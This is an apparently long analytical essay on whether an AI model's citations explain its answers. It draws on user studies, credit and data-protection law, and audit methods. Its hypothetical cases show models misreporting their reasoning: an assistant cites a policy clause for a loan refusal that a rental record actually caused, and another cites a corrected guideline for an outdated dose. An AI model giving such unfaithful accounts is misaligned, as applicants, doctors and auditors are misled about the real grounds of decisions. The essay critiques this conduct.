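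The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a test, which *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. The test gives different results for the bridge depending on which Q we choose.

| Question | Does citing A answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why "1932" rather than "I don't know"? | Yes, if the model couldn't have answered from memory |
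| Why "1932" rather than "1950"? | Yes, if the year came from A, since nothing in the input gives 1950 |
| Why "1932" rather than "1930"? | No, because C gives 1930 just as A gives 1932 |
| Why these three passages rather than other pages? | No, because the queries and the ranking settled that earlier |

Citing both A and B comes closer to answering the third question, since only one passage gives 1930. But the number of passages may have made no difference. The model may have had 1932 in memory or favoured whichever passage came first, and the citation markers would look the same. A counterfactual run without B could help test this. If the answer switches to 1930, B's agreement with A is part of the reason the model didn't follow C.

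Citations also don't show the step from the passages to the answer. If the assistant answers "eight years" and cites one passage for 1924 and another for 1932, most readers will assume that it subtracted, but it might have taken "eight years" from memory and cited the two dates because they fit. If it answers "nine years" from the same two passages, the citations are just as accurate, but they don't show whether it miscalculated or counted both the first and the last calendar year.

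Citations may still explain something despite this objection. The same paper that quotes Lipton reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts whether all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks older theories can handle the ones that are. Even on the contrastive view, a citation answers some why-questions. According to *Contrastive Explanation*, people ask contrastive questions when they expected something different. A reader who has never seen 1930 as the opening year won't ask why the model rejected it, and may be satisfied with A. A reader who has a reason to think the answer is wrong is the most likely to need more.

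An assistant could anticipate that reader by writing that C probably confused the opening with the joining of the arch. This would be useful, but the model generates this explanation too, and it can be plausible without being faithful.

### Grounds without a history

The best defence of citations is that most readers don't want to know what caused the model to give its answer. Someone who asks when a bridge opened wants the right year and a way to check it. They are no more interested in the model's internal process than in the thoughts of an encyclopedia's author.

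Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, made a similar distinction in 1938 between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream is part of the history of the idea, but no chemist would offer it as evidence. The evidence comes from experiments, including ones that Kekulé had nothing to do with.

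Moral philosophers separate reasons in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), normative reasons are roughly those that favour an action, and motivating reasons are those for which someone acts. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, shows that either can exist without the other. In his example, someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and the person hasn't noticed, the ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate them.

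Passage A is similarly a reason to answer "1932", whether or not the model used it. On this view, post-rationalised citations are no worse than Kekulé's later experiments.

An experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives this defence some empirical support. Participants judged whether short answers about three science news articles were correct. The researchers had a model write plausible but incorrect answers, which made up 30% of the total on average. One group could consult the full article. Another saw three paragraphs from it, which a keyword search had matched to the finished answer. A third saw a model's written justification of the answer.

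The three paragraphs had no part in producing the answers, yet people who saw them judged the answers about as accurately as people who saw the full article, and faster. For complex answers, the full article may have been better. People who saw the written justifications were also quick, but they missed more of the errors. So a passage can help people check an answer without having any causal link to it, and may well be safer than a fluent account of why the answer is right.

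### Judges, scholars and shoppers

Defenders can add that we accept support from people even when they find it after reaching their conclusions. Scholars often know a fact for years before they look up a reference for it. In 1929 the American federal judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote that judges decide by a "hunch" and that the reasoning appears only in the written opinion. Appeal courts still review the opinion rather than the hunch.

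People may not even know what caused their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. The shoppers never mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all of them denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by inferring a plausible cause, much as an observer would. Such an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

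Something similar seems to happen when a model cites a passage because the passage's words match the answer. It would be unfair to reject a model's citations for a failing we tolerate in footnotes.

The parallel is weaker than it looks, though, because institutions hold people to the reasons they state. If a judge rules for a tenant on the ground that the landlord gave too little notice, later courts may have to apply that rule to other tenants, even if the judge really decided out of sympathy. Models are not held to their citations in this way. When someone asks the question again, the model computes its probabilities afresh, and its input may not include the earlier answer.

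Without such a commitment, a stated reason seems to help predict future conduct only if it was the actual reason for the decision. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant for lacking a certificate. The applicant earns the certificate and applies again, and the manager rejects them again. Lacking the certificate may have been a good reason to reject the first application, but it evidently wasn't the manager's actual reason.

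### When the source is corrected

Correcting a source is one way to test this reply on a model. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as 40 mg and cites the hospital's guideline, which contains that figure. The hospital then finds that the figure is wrong and corrects it to 20 mg. A doctor who took the citation as an explanation will now expect the assistant to answer 20 mg. It may or may not do so, depending on how the model produced the first answer and how it handles conflicting information.

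| Source of the first answer | Was the citation faithful? | Answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline, with no other source for 40 mg | Yes | 20 mg |
| The guideline, but an old copy is also among the passages | Yes | 20 mg or 40 mg |
| Memory, in a model that gives way to passages | No | 20 mg |
| Memory, in a model that keeps to what it remembers | No | 40 mg |

The first and last rows fit the reply, but the other two don't. In the second row, the model did take its answer from the guideline, but the answer may not change because the model can fall back on the old copy. In the third, the guideline played no part in the first answer, yet the doctor's prediction comes true. The third case may be common, since the three commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested nearly always followed a false sentence placed directly before a question.

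So the reply needs an amendment. Predicting the new answer requires knowing how the answer depends on the source, and specifically how it responds to this particular change. A hospital that wants to know what its assistant will answer should put the corrected guideline into the system and ask the question again, rather than try to infer the answer from the old citation.

The reply still succeeds against the defence it was aimed at. Support is the same in all four rows, so a reader who has only a supported citation can't tell them apart, and the difference between 20 mg and 40 mg could hurt a patient. In the last row, the assistant may even cite the corrected guideline for the old dose, as the models in Abbas and colleagues' experiment did with altered dates. A doctor who opens the link would notice the mismatch.

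The hospital also has to find the old answers that need correcting. It can search its records for every answer that cites the guideline. Whether the model used the guideline doesn't matter here, because all of those answers refer readers to a figure that was wrong. The dangerous cases are answers where the model took 40 mg from the guideline but cited something else or nothing, and the search would find those only if the model had cited every source it used.

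### What readers do with a citation

The argument that citations give readers grounds they can check assumes that readers treat them that way. Wallat and colleagues left the question of how misleading citations affect readers' trust to user studies, and several now exist.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations came from a web search run on the finished answer, so none of them could be faithful. Some participants instead got random links from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

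Ding and colleagues report that the increase held even for random citations, but their figures don't show this clearly. In their regression, having citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27. That leaves a gain of about 0.13, which is small enough to be due to chance.

The apparent penalty for random links is also doubtful. Citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and participants had to hover over one to see its address. They did this for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). For those checks to lower the overall average by 0.27, participants would have had to rate each checked answer almost three points lower. The checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, which is much too high for that, and ratings didn't fall after someone had discovered a random link. Much of the difference in ratings between valid and random links may therefore reflect who happened to be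 in each group.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. References increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, by as much when the references were broken or invented as when they were valid. By topic, the increase in trust was clear for only three of the nine questions, those about inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they encouraged some checking.

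People's choices between answers show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' votes between pairs of answers from models with web search. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular by nearly the same amount as citations that were irrelevant to it (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Developers train models on such preferences, so a model trained on these votes could learn that an irrelevant citation is almost as good as a relevant one. However, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people who compared answers to scientific questions preferred fewer citations overall but a greater variety of them.

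Few people open the cited links. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. People hovered over source details about 25 times on average when the details were permanently visible in a footer or sidebar, compared with 4 or 5 times when they were hidden, though larger cards are also easier to cross by accident. In every design, people clicked less than once on average. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even though their task was to judge accuracy, the students hovered and clicked at rates below 25% for every chatbot, and they were mostly satisfied with the answers.

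Answers often include no link for the user to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which the user replied to a checkable claim. The assistant appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of them but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of their replies. The records don't include clicks, so this last figure covers only the checking that users did by replying to the assistant.

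People who check citations tend to already have doubts. Ding and colleagues found lower trust among people who looked at the citations. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A citation that raises trust may therefore make readers less likely to check it.

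Sources can still help when they contradict the answer. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people hard yes-or-no questions with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Without sources, people agreed with 78.2% of Theta's wrong answers. When the answers included three links, this fell to 68.2%, while agreement with correct answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%. People clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, but 45 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it.

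This is a real improvement, but people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta also gave supporting details, as most chatbots do, people accepted 76.9% of them, almost as many as with a bare answer. The links were also unusually good. Another system had found them, and they were real, relevant and generally accurate even where Theta was wrong. If a model selected a link because it agreed with a wrong answer, the link would not help the reader notice the error.

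Citations may work better when they lead to a record of how the answer was produced. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open the analysis steps behind a chatbot's claim about a dataset. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate than they did with no explanation. They rated incorrect claims as less accurate than they did with no explanation or with the program code. Software can log and display the steps of a data analysis, but nobody can yet produce such a log for the step from passage A to "1932".

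None of these experiments compared faithful with unfaithful citations to the same page, so they can't show how many readers take a citation as a causal report. However, one participant in Kim and colleagues' study complained that Theta's one-sentence answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion". That person apparently took the supporting details in the longer answers as an account of the process. A direct test would show people a cited answer, tell them that the source has changed, and ask them what the assistant will answer now.

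### What each purpose needs

Whether a citation is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. The four main purposes have different requirements.

| Purpose | The person's question | What the citation must provide | Is a post-rationalised citation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Is this true? | Support, and a link to the exact passage | Yes |
| Predicting | What will the system answer if this source changes? | Dependence | No, though the prediction may come true anyway |
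| Contesting | What would I have to disprove to change the answer? | Dependence, and the evidence on both sides | No |
| Debugging | Where did the error come from? | Use and dependence, including uncited influences | No |

Citations have to meet only modest requirements to help readers check an answer, and the experiments suggest working on these first. A short passage beside the claim is more useful than a link that almost nobody opens. A source that someone chose independently of the answer is better still, because it might contradict it.

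A citation that supports an answer the model reached for other reasons can do the most harm when someone wants to contest that answer. Suppose an assistant advises an official to refuse a housing benefit and cites a record of the applicant's income. The applicant proves that the record is out of date. If the advice really depended on a note in the system prompt or on something in the model's memory, the assistant may give the same advice again and cite another document, after the applicant has spent weeks challenging a record that made no difference. To contest the advice properly, the applicant also needs to know which favourable evidence the assistant saw and what outweighed it, as in the earlier question about passage C. In some places, people have a legal right to an explanation in cases like this.

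Debugging needs the most information. If the bridge assistant starts answering 1930, a developer has to find out whether the cause is C, the user's remark or a search that no longer returns A. Knowing which passage the model used points to a possible cause but may not be enough to fix the error, because the model could then take the same wrong year from another page. The developer can get most of this information by logging the queries, the search results and the prompt, without asking the model to cite anything.

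## What the law asks of an explanation

Several laws entitle people to an explanation of a decision that affects them, partly so that they can contest it. None was written with citations in mind, and their requirements differ enough that the same citation could satisfy one rule and fail another. US credit law and EU data protection law require an account of what actually led to a decision. The EU's AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A US exemption for medical software requires that a health professional be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations.

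### A loan refused under the wrong clause

Suppose a lender uses an assistant built on a language model to decide on personal loans. For each application, the model receives the lender's policy and the applicant's file. One applicant spends 42% of her income on debt payments, and clause 4.2 of the policy allows the lender to refuse anyone above 40%. Her file also contains a screening company's record of two missed rent payments. The assistant refuses the loan and cites clause 4.2.

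The citation passes a support test, because the clause allows a refusal at 42%. The lender then runs the application 20 times with each of several versions of the input.

| What the assistant receives | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 19 |
| Debt payments lowered to 30% of income | 18 |
| Clause 4.2 removed | 19 |
| Rental record removed | 2 |
| Rental record removed and debt payments lowered | 1 |

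The missed rent caused the refusal, and the debt payments made almost no difference. But the applicant sees only clause 4.2, so she may spend a year paying off her credit card, apply again and get the same answer. If the rental record belongs to someone else with her name, she has no reason to ask for a correction.

### Actual reasons in US credit law

In the US, this case falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements it. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that refuses a completed consumer application normally has 30 days to notify the applicant in writing. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

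The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Under the rule, referring to the lender's "internal standards or policies" is not enough. A notice that says only "refused under clause 4.2 of our lending policy" therefore fails, even if that clause was the reason.

The lender could turn the citation into a specific reason, such as "debt payments too high for income". Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender could reply that the model considered the debt payments, since they were in its input. But the notice would still fail because it leaves out the missed rent, and the lender must disclose the principal reasons.

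The commentary also distinguishes naming a source from giving a reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to disclose that it relied on information from an outside source. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that when a consumer report contributes to a refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied it. Under Regulation B, however, telling applicants that the lender used a credit report doesn't count as giving a reason. If the lender refused the loan because the report shows unpaid debts, the notice has to mention those debts.

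Even a faithful citation to the rental record might not be enough if it names only the document. A citation to the line about the two missed payments would come much closer. The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the commentary accepts "length of residence" as a reason, and the lender needn't add that it was too short. Regulation B therefore requires very little detail, but that detail must be true. Citations could supply what the notice needs if they were faithful and specific and covered all the principal reasons, but a lender can't tell from the citations alone whether they are faithful and complete.

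### Choosing the principal reasons

For scoring systems, which give an applicant points for each factor, the commentary describes ways to identify the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. The principal reasons are then the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

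Suppose a scoring system gave the applicant 20 points for payment history (average 45), 30 for debt payments (average 38) and 10 for length of residence (average 12). Her shortfalls are 25, 8 and 2, so payment history comes first. This answers the contrastive question of why she failed when other applicants just passed.

A language model doesn't give points to each factor, so a lender would have to estimate their effects another way, such as with the runs in the table. The regulation doesn't prescribe one method and accepts others that produce substantially similar results. That similarity seems hard to show for a model that has no points to compare.

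It is also unclear whether the assistant is a scoring system or a judgmental system. For a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors "actually scored". For a judgmental system, they must relate to what was "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". The assistant fits neither description neatly, because it doesn't add up points and isn't a person. The general requirement covers factors "considered or scored", so it probably applies to the assistant either way.

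The reference to a person matters if a loan officer makes the final decision. If the officer reads the file, applies clause 4.2 and refuses the loan because of the debt payments, those payments are the actual reason, whatever led the assistant to recommend refusal. This does not hold if the officer accepts every recommendation without opening the file. Under the commentary, lenders that combine scoring with human judgement must draw their reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. By analogy, if the assistant screens out an applicant before an officer sees the file, the reasons must come from the assistant.

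A lender could avoid much of this problem by having ordinary software apply the clause. If a program rejects every applicant above 40% before the model receives the file, the debt payments are the actual reason for the refusal. The commentary already requires lenders to disclose a factor that triggers an automatic refusal, and citing the clause would be accurate because the program applied it.

### The withdrawn circulars and newer US rules

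The CFPB once had two circulars that applied these rules to algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders not to base credit decisions on complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) added that lenders using AI may not rely on the CFPB's checklist of sample reasons if those reasons don't "specifically and accurately" indicate the principal reasons for a decision.

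The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's account of how the rules apply to AI but left the rules themselves in place. The commentary on actual factors still stands, and so does a similar instruction in Appendix C of the regulation, which CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal rules, still carried in August 2026. Under that instruction, a lender doesn't satisfy the notice requirement "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" in its notice, because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate. A model that cites whichever clause happens to fit its answer is doing much the same thing as a lender that picks the closest item on a list.

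The CFPB has since amended other parts of Regulation B. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. They narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, add conditions for special-purpose credit programs and remove the "effects test". Under that test, a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend them.

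Without the effects test, a discrimination claim under the regulation depends more on why the lender refused the applicant, so giving false reasons could do more harm. PYMNTS reports that the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. If the assistant cites clause 4.2 when the rental record led to the refusal, neither the applicant nor the lender's staff has any reason to look for such a proxy.

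Colorado law will soon require more than reasons. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that expressly cover both activities and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

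A list of citations can't replace a list of data, because the model also receives data that it doesn't cite. If "used" means everything in the input, a bank can produce the list of data from its logs alone. The applicant could then see and correct the rental record, but she couldn't learn from the list that the record mattered more than her debt payments.

### What the EU court requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading judgment on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerns an explanation that apparently didn't match the decision.

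A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But this information suggested that her credit was very good, and the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information was false.

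The EU court held that people in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". If the real assessment differed from the one described to her, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it reached the real result. As in the US commentary, "actually" means that a plausible account of some other process isn't enough.

The court also said that an explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, and the company must explain the system even if it is complex.

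For the loan applicant, a citation to clause 4.2 fails the requirement about personal data because the clause contains no data about her. A citation to her rental record would be better, provided the model actually used it, but it still wouldn't describe how the assistant got from the record to the refusal.

The court also suggested a simpler kind of explanation, writing that it might be enough to tell the person "the extent to which a variation" in their data would have led to a different result. In the loan case, the lender could tell the applicant that the assistant would probably have approved the loan without the two missed rent payments, but not if she had only reduced her debts. This describes how the decision depends on her data, which is information that comes from the counterfactual runs and is not in any citation.

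The two parts of the judgment require different explanations when either of two facts would have been enough for a refusal. Suppose the assistant refuses the loan if its input includes the missed rent, the high debt payments or both. When both are present, changing only one would not change the decision. An explanation of which data the system used may have to mention both, and Regulation B would probably treat both as principal reasons. An explanation based on variation should tell the applicant that she needs to fix both. Citing only one would mislead her, even if the model did use that fact.

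Companies sometimes object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access in such cases, but the court ruled that a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. If a lender's system prompt is needed to explain the decision, the lender therefore couldn't withhold it merely by calling it confidential.

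This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision may still be covered even if a loan officer signs it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court treated a credit score itself as an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. A recommendation from the loan assistant could also count as an automated decision if officers nearly always follow it.

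### The system's role and the main elements of the decision

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions made with human involvement. *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives this right to people affected by a decision that an organisation, called the deployer, takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system". The deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing a person's creditworthiness.

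A citation doesn't describe the system's role. The applicant would need to know, for example, whether the assistant made the decision, recommended it or only summarised her file for an officer. The lender can write this description itself, and it would be the same for most applicants.

"Main elements" is harder to interpret. It could mean the deployer's official grounds for the decision, in which case clause 4.2 and the debt payments might be enough. It could also mean the facts that determined the outcome, in which case the explanation must include the missed rent. The Act's recitals support the second reading, because under them the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and a false reason is a poor basis. But the article has no equivalent of the word "actually", so a lender could reasonably argue for the first reading until a court decides.

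Article 13 is meant to give deployers what they need for such explanations. It requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, the instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a provider presents citations as that information, the instructions ought to state whether the citations show support for the answer or the model's actual reasons for giving it. A lender that doesn't know which they show can't safely copy them into a letter to an applicant.

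The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the Act in July 2026 but left Article 86 unchanged.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86, right to an explanation | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13 and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems already on the market before the high-risk rules apply | Covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
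| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that don't include Article 86. According to the law firm Cobalt, the high-risk requirements now start in December 2027 for uses that include creditworthiness assessment.

In December 2026, Article 86 formally applies, but the rule that makes a loan assistant "high-risk" does not. The lender has the stronger argument that it doesn't yet owe an explanation, because the Act defers the obligations of anyone operating a high-risk system that is already in use, and these appear to include the duty to explain. An applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III and so doesn't need the classification rule. An applicant who wants an explanation today would do better to rely on the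 GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

### A basis that a doctor can review

Citations best satisfy rules that require grounds someone can check. The US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats some medical software as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Section 520(o)(1)(E) exempts certain software that supports health professionals' decisions if, among other conditions, it enables them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, and it gives patients no right to an explanation.

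Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends a maximum daily dose of 20 mg and links to the guideline that sets this limit. A doctor can read the guideline and judge the recommendation without knowing whether the model took the dose from it or from memory. If "basis" means the medical grounds, a post-rationalised citation can therefore meet this condition as long as it supports the recommendation.

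The *OpenBioRQ* study of biomedical citations found that cited sources don't always support the claims they are attached to. A doctor who opens a link that doesn't support the recommendation has only the assistant's own statement to review.

In its guidance on the exemption, finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends providing more than links. The 2022 version recommends a plain-language summary of the logic or methods behind the software's recommendations, the data they rest on and the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing the relevant facts about the patient and flagging missing or unexpected data. The revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but the statutory condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation still applies.

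The facts about the patient matter for the same reason as the rental record. Suppose the guideline sets the limit at 40 mg for most adults and 20 mg for people with poor kidney function. The assistant recommends 20 mg because of a kidney test from three years ago but cites only the guideline. The citation supports the lower limit for these patients, but the doctor can't see that the recommendation depends on an old test. To review the basis properly, the doctor needs both the guideline and the test result with its date.

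The condition concerns what the software is intended to enable, so software can meet it even if doctors don't read the sources. The chatbot users in He and Liu's experiment rarely opened a source. Doctors may behave differently, but a company that knew its users almost never opened the links would find it harder to argue that it didn't intend them to rely primarily on the recommendations.

### Standards without legal force

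The clearest official statement that an explanation should be faithful is a non-binding report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its "explanation" principle is that a system should provide evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. A citation that supports an answer is evidence, so it can meet this principle.

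Another principle, "explanation accuracy", requires an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or accurately reflects the system's process. The refusal that cites clause 4.2 fails this requirement even if refusing the loan was right, because the report distinguishes explanation accuracy from the accuracy of the decision. A post-rationalised citation would also fail, even if its source were correct.

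Under the other two principles, explanations should be meaningful to their audience, and a system should recognise the limits of its knowledge. An explanation for a loan applicant can be simpler than one for an engineer. Citations can therefore be short, but whatever an explanation includes still has to be accurate.

Financial supervisors have been more willing to accept imperfect explanations. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss the problem in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, which supports financial supervisors worldwide. They note that the usual techniques for explaining complex models have serious limitations, including inaccurate and unstable results. They suggest that authorities may need to let a bank use a better-performing model that it can't fully explain, provided the bank assesses the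 risks and adds safeguards.

This approach could allow a bank to use the loan assistant without a complete account of how it works. The citations could still be inaccurate, and the bank would still have to give the applicant the actual reasons for its decision. A supervisor assesses whether the bank can manage the risks across thousands of decisions, so a bank could satisfy its supervisor with good overall error rates and still send this applicant a false reason.

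PYMNTS reported in November 2026 that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is also giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

### No known ruling on citations

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on whether a language model's citations count as an explanation. The US credit rules, the EU judgment and the AI Act's article on explanations don't mention such citations. US bank examiners may already have addressed the question without the public knowing, since supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, but such a finding would give other lenders no guidance.

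If the loan case reached a regulator, the lender's best argument would be that clause 4.2 was a valid ground for refusing the loan. This argument is weak under Regulation B, which requires the lender to give the factors it actually considered, not ones that could have justified the refusal. It is no stronger under the GDPR after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. It might succeed under Article 86 of the AI Act, depending on what "main elements" means.

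The applicant's main difficulty would be proving her case. The letter cites a real clause, her debt payments are above the limit, and she can't rerun the assistant with the rental record removed. In the EU, she could complain to a data protection authority. Under the GDPR, that authority can obtain from the lender all the information it needs for its work, which could include the prompt, the file and the logs of her application.

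## How an auditor could test citations

A data protection authority that obtains the loan applicant's file, the prompt and the logs still has to decide how much weight to give the citation of clause 4.2. If the lender hires an auditor before anyone complains, the auditor has to make the same decision, usually for thousands of answers.

### Who would accept a citation as evidence

Some builders of compliance software almost treat citations as sufficient. Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, describes an assistant tested on 298 US tax documents. It must tie every statement to a document and page range, and it declines to answer when the documents offer too little support. Shanivendra presents this as explainable and auditable, because tax analysts must be able to verify each claim and understand its provenance. The evaluation covers retrieval, citation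 correctness, unsupported claims, abstention and usefulness. Good results would show that analysts can verify the answers but wouldn't establish provenance, since a model could meet every requirement while answering from memory.

Others accept citations only after testing them. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) covers anti-money-laundering work, where a bank needs a written rationale it can defend. Without retrieval, the model scored 0.62 for citation validity and 0.54 for evidence support. Retrieval raised these scores to 0.96 and 0.83, and the full system, which includes a verifier that rejects invalid citations, reached 0.98 and 0.88. The paper argues that the few remaining failures matter because one invented policy reference can invalidate a whole record. These tests measure only validity and support, whereas Khan and Bhuyan conclude that developers have to measure citation faithfulness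 separately from the accuracy of answers.

The most cautious view is that citations only help people check an answer. Buchmann and Gurevych's account of citations as corroboration fits this view. So do the ratings in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which cover twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Ansari classes retrieval and citation logging as deployable because major vendors already offer it. But the model writes the citations itself, and the logs are not tamper-evident. Across twelve combinations of adversary and skill level, Ansari rates the mechanism "partial" in four, "inadequate" in two, and not applicable in the other six.

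Testing first seems the most defensible policy, provided that the auditor certifies only what the tests measured.

### Writing the certificate first

"The assistant's citations are reliable" is too vague to test. For the hospital assistant that recommends doses, an auditor could try to certify statements like these, with thresholds that the hospital chooses:

- The cited passage backs the claim in at least 95% of citations.
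- When a fact changes in every retrieved passage, the answer follows the change in at least 95% of cases.
- When a user's suggestion changes the answer, the assistant names the suggestion in at least 90% of cases. When it makes no difference, the assistant names it in at most 10%.

The available tests cover support, dependence and one part of completeness. None of them, including value substitution, can establish that the model used the cited passage in the original run, so their results don't justify certifying the citations as "faithful."

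The auditor should also set the scoring rules in advance. Khan and Bhuyan wrote down their main outcome and their list of comparisons before they scored anything. An auditor paid by the provider has even more reason to do this, because there are many defensible ways to count a citation and some make the provider look better than others.

### Running the tests

1. **Sample real questions.** Draw them at random from the system's logs, separately for each subject and language.
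2. **Test support.** Have raters open each cited passage and judge whether it backs the claim. An LLM judge can do most of this work if people check a random part of it. Count pages that won't open separately.
3. **Test dependence.** Change a fact in every retrieved passage, including the titles, and ask again. Delete passages too, singly and together.
4. **Test completeness.** Choose the influences to check, such as users' suggestions, and remove them one at a time. Score false attributions as well as omissions.
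5. **Run unedited controls.** Repeat the original question as often as the edited one, and subtract the changes that occur without an edit.
6. **Report every rate with an interval,** for each subject, along with the number of cases left out.

Sampling each subject and language separately matters because citations differ between them. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, put mental health questions to three free AI search products. Commercial health sites received 22.6% of all citations in English but 33.7% for questions about medication. An audit in English alone would miss that ChatGPT gave no citations in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of those in Japanese.

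The dependence test will not cover every answer. Value substitution requires the answer and the passages to share a number, and Abbas and colleagues found a shared number in only 16.5% of long explanations and 21.8% of list answers. They also had to discard 19% to 24% of their records as undetermined. A certificate based on this test should therefore state what share of answers it covers, because the dates in a hospital's answers could pass while its advice on treatment went untested.

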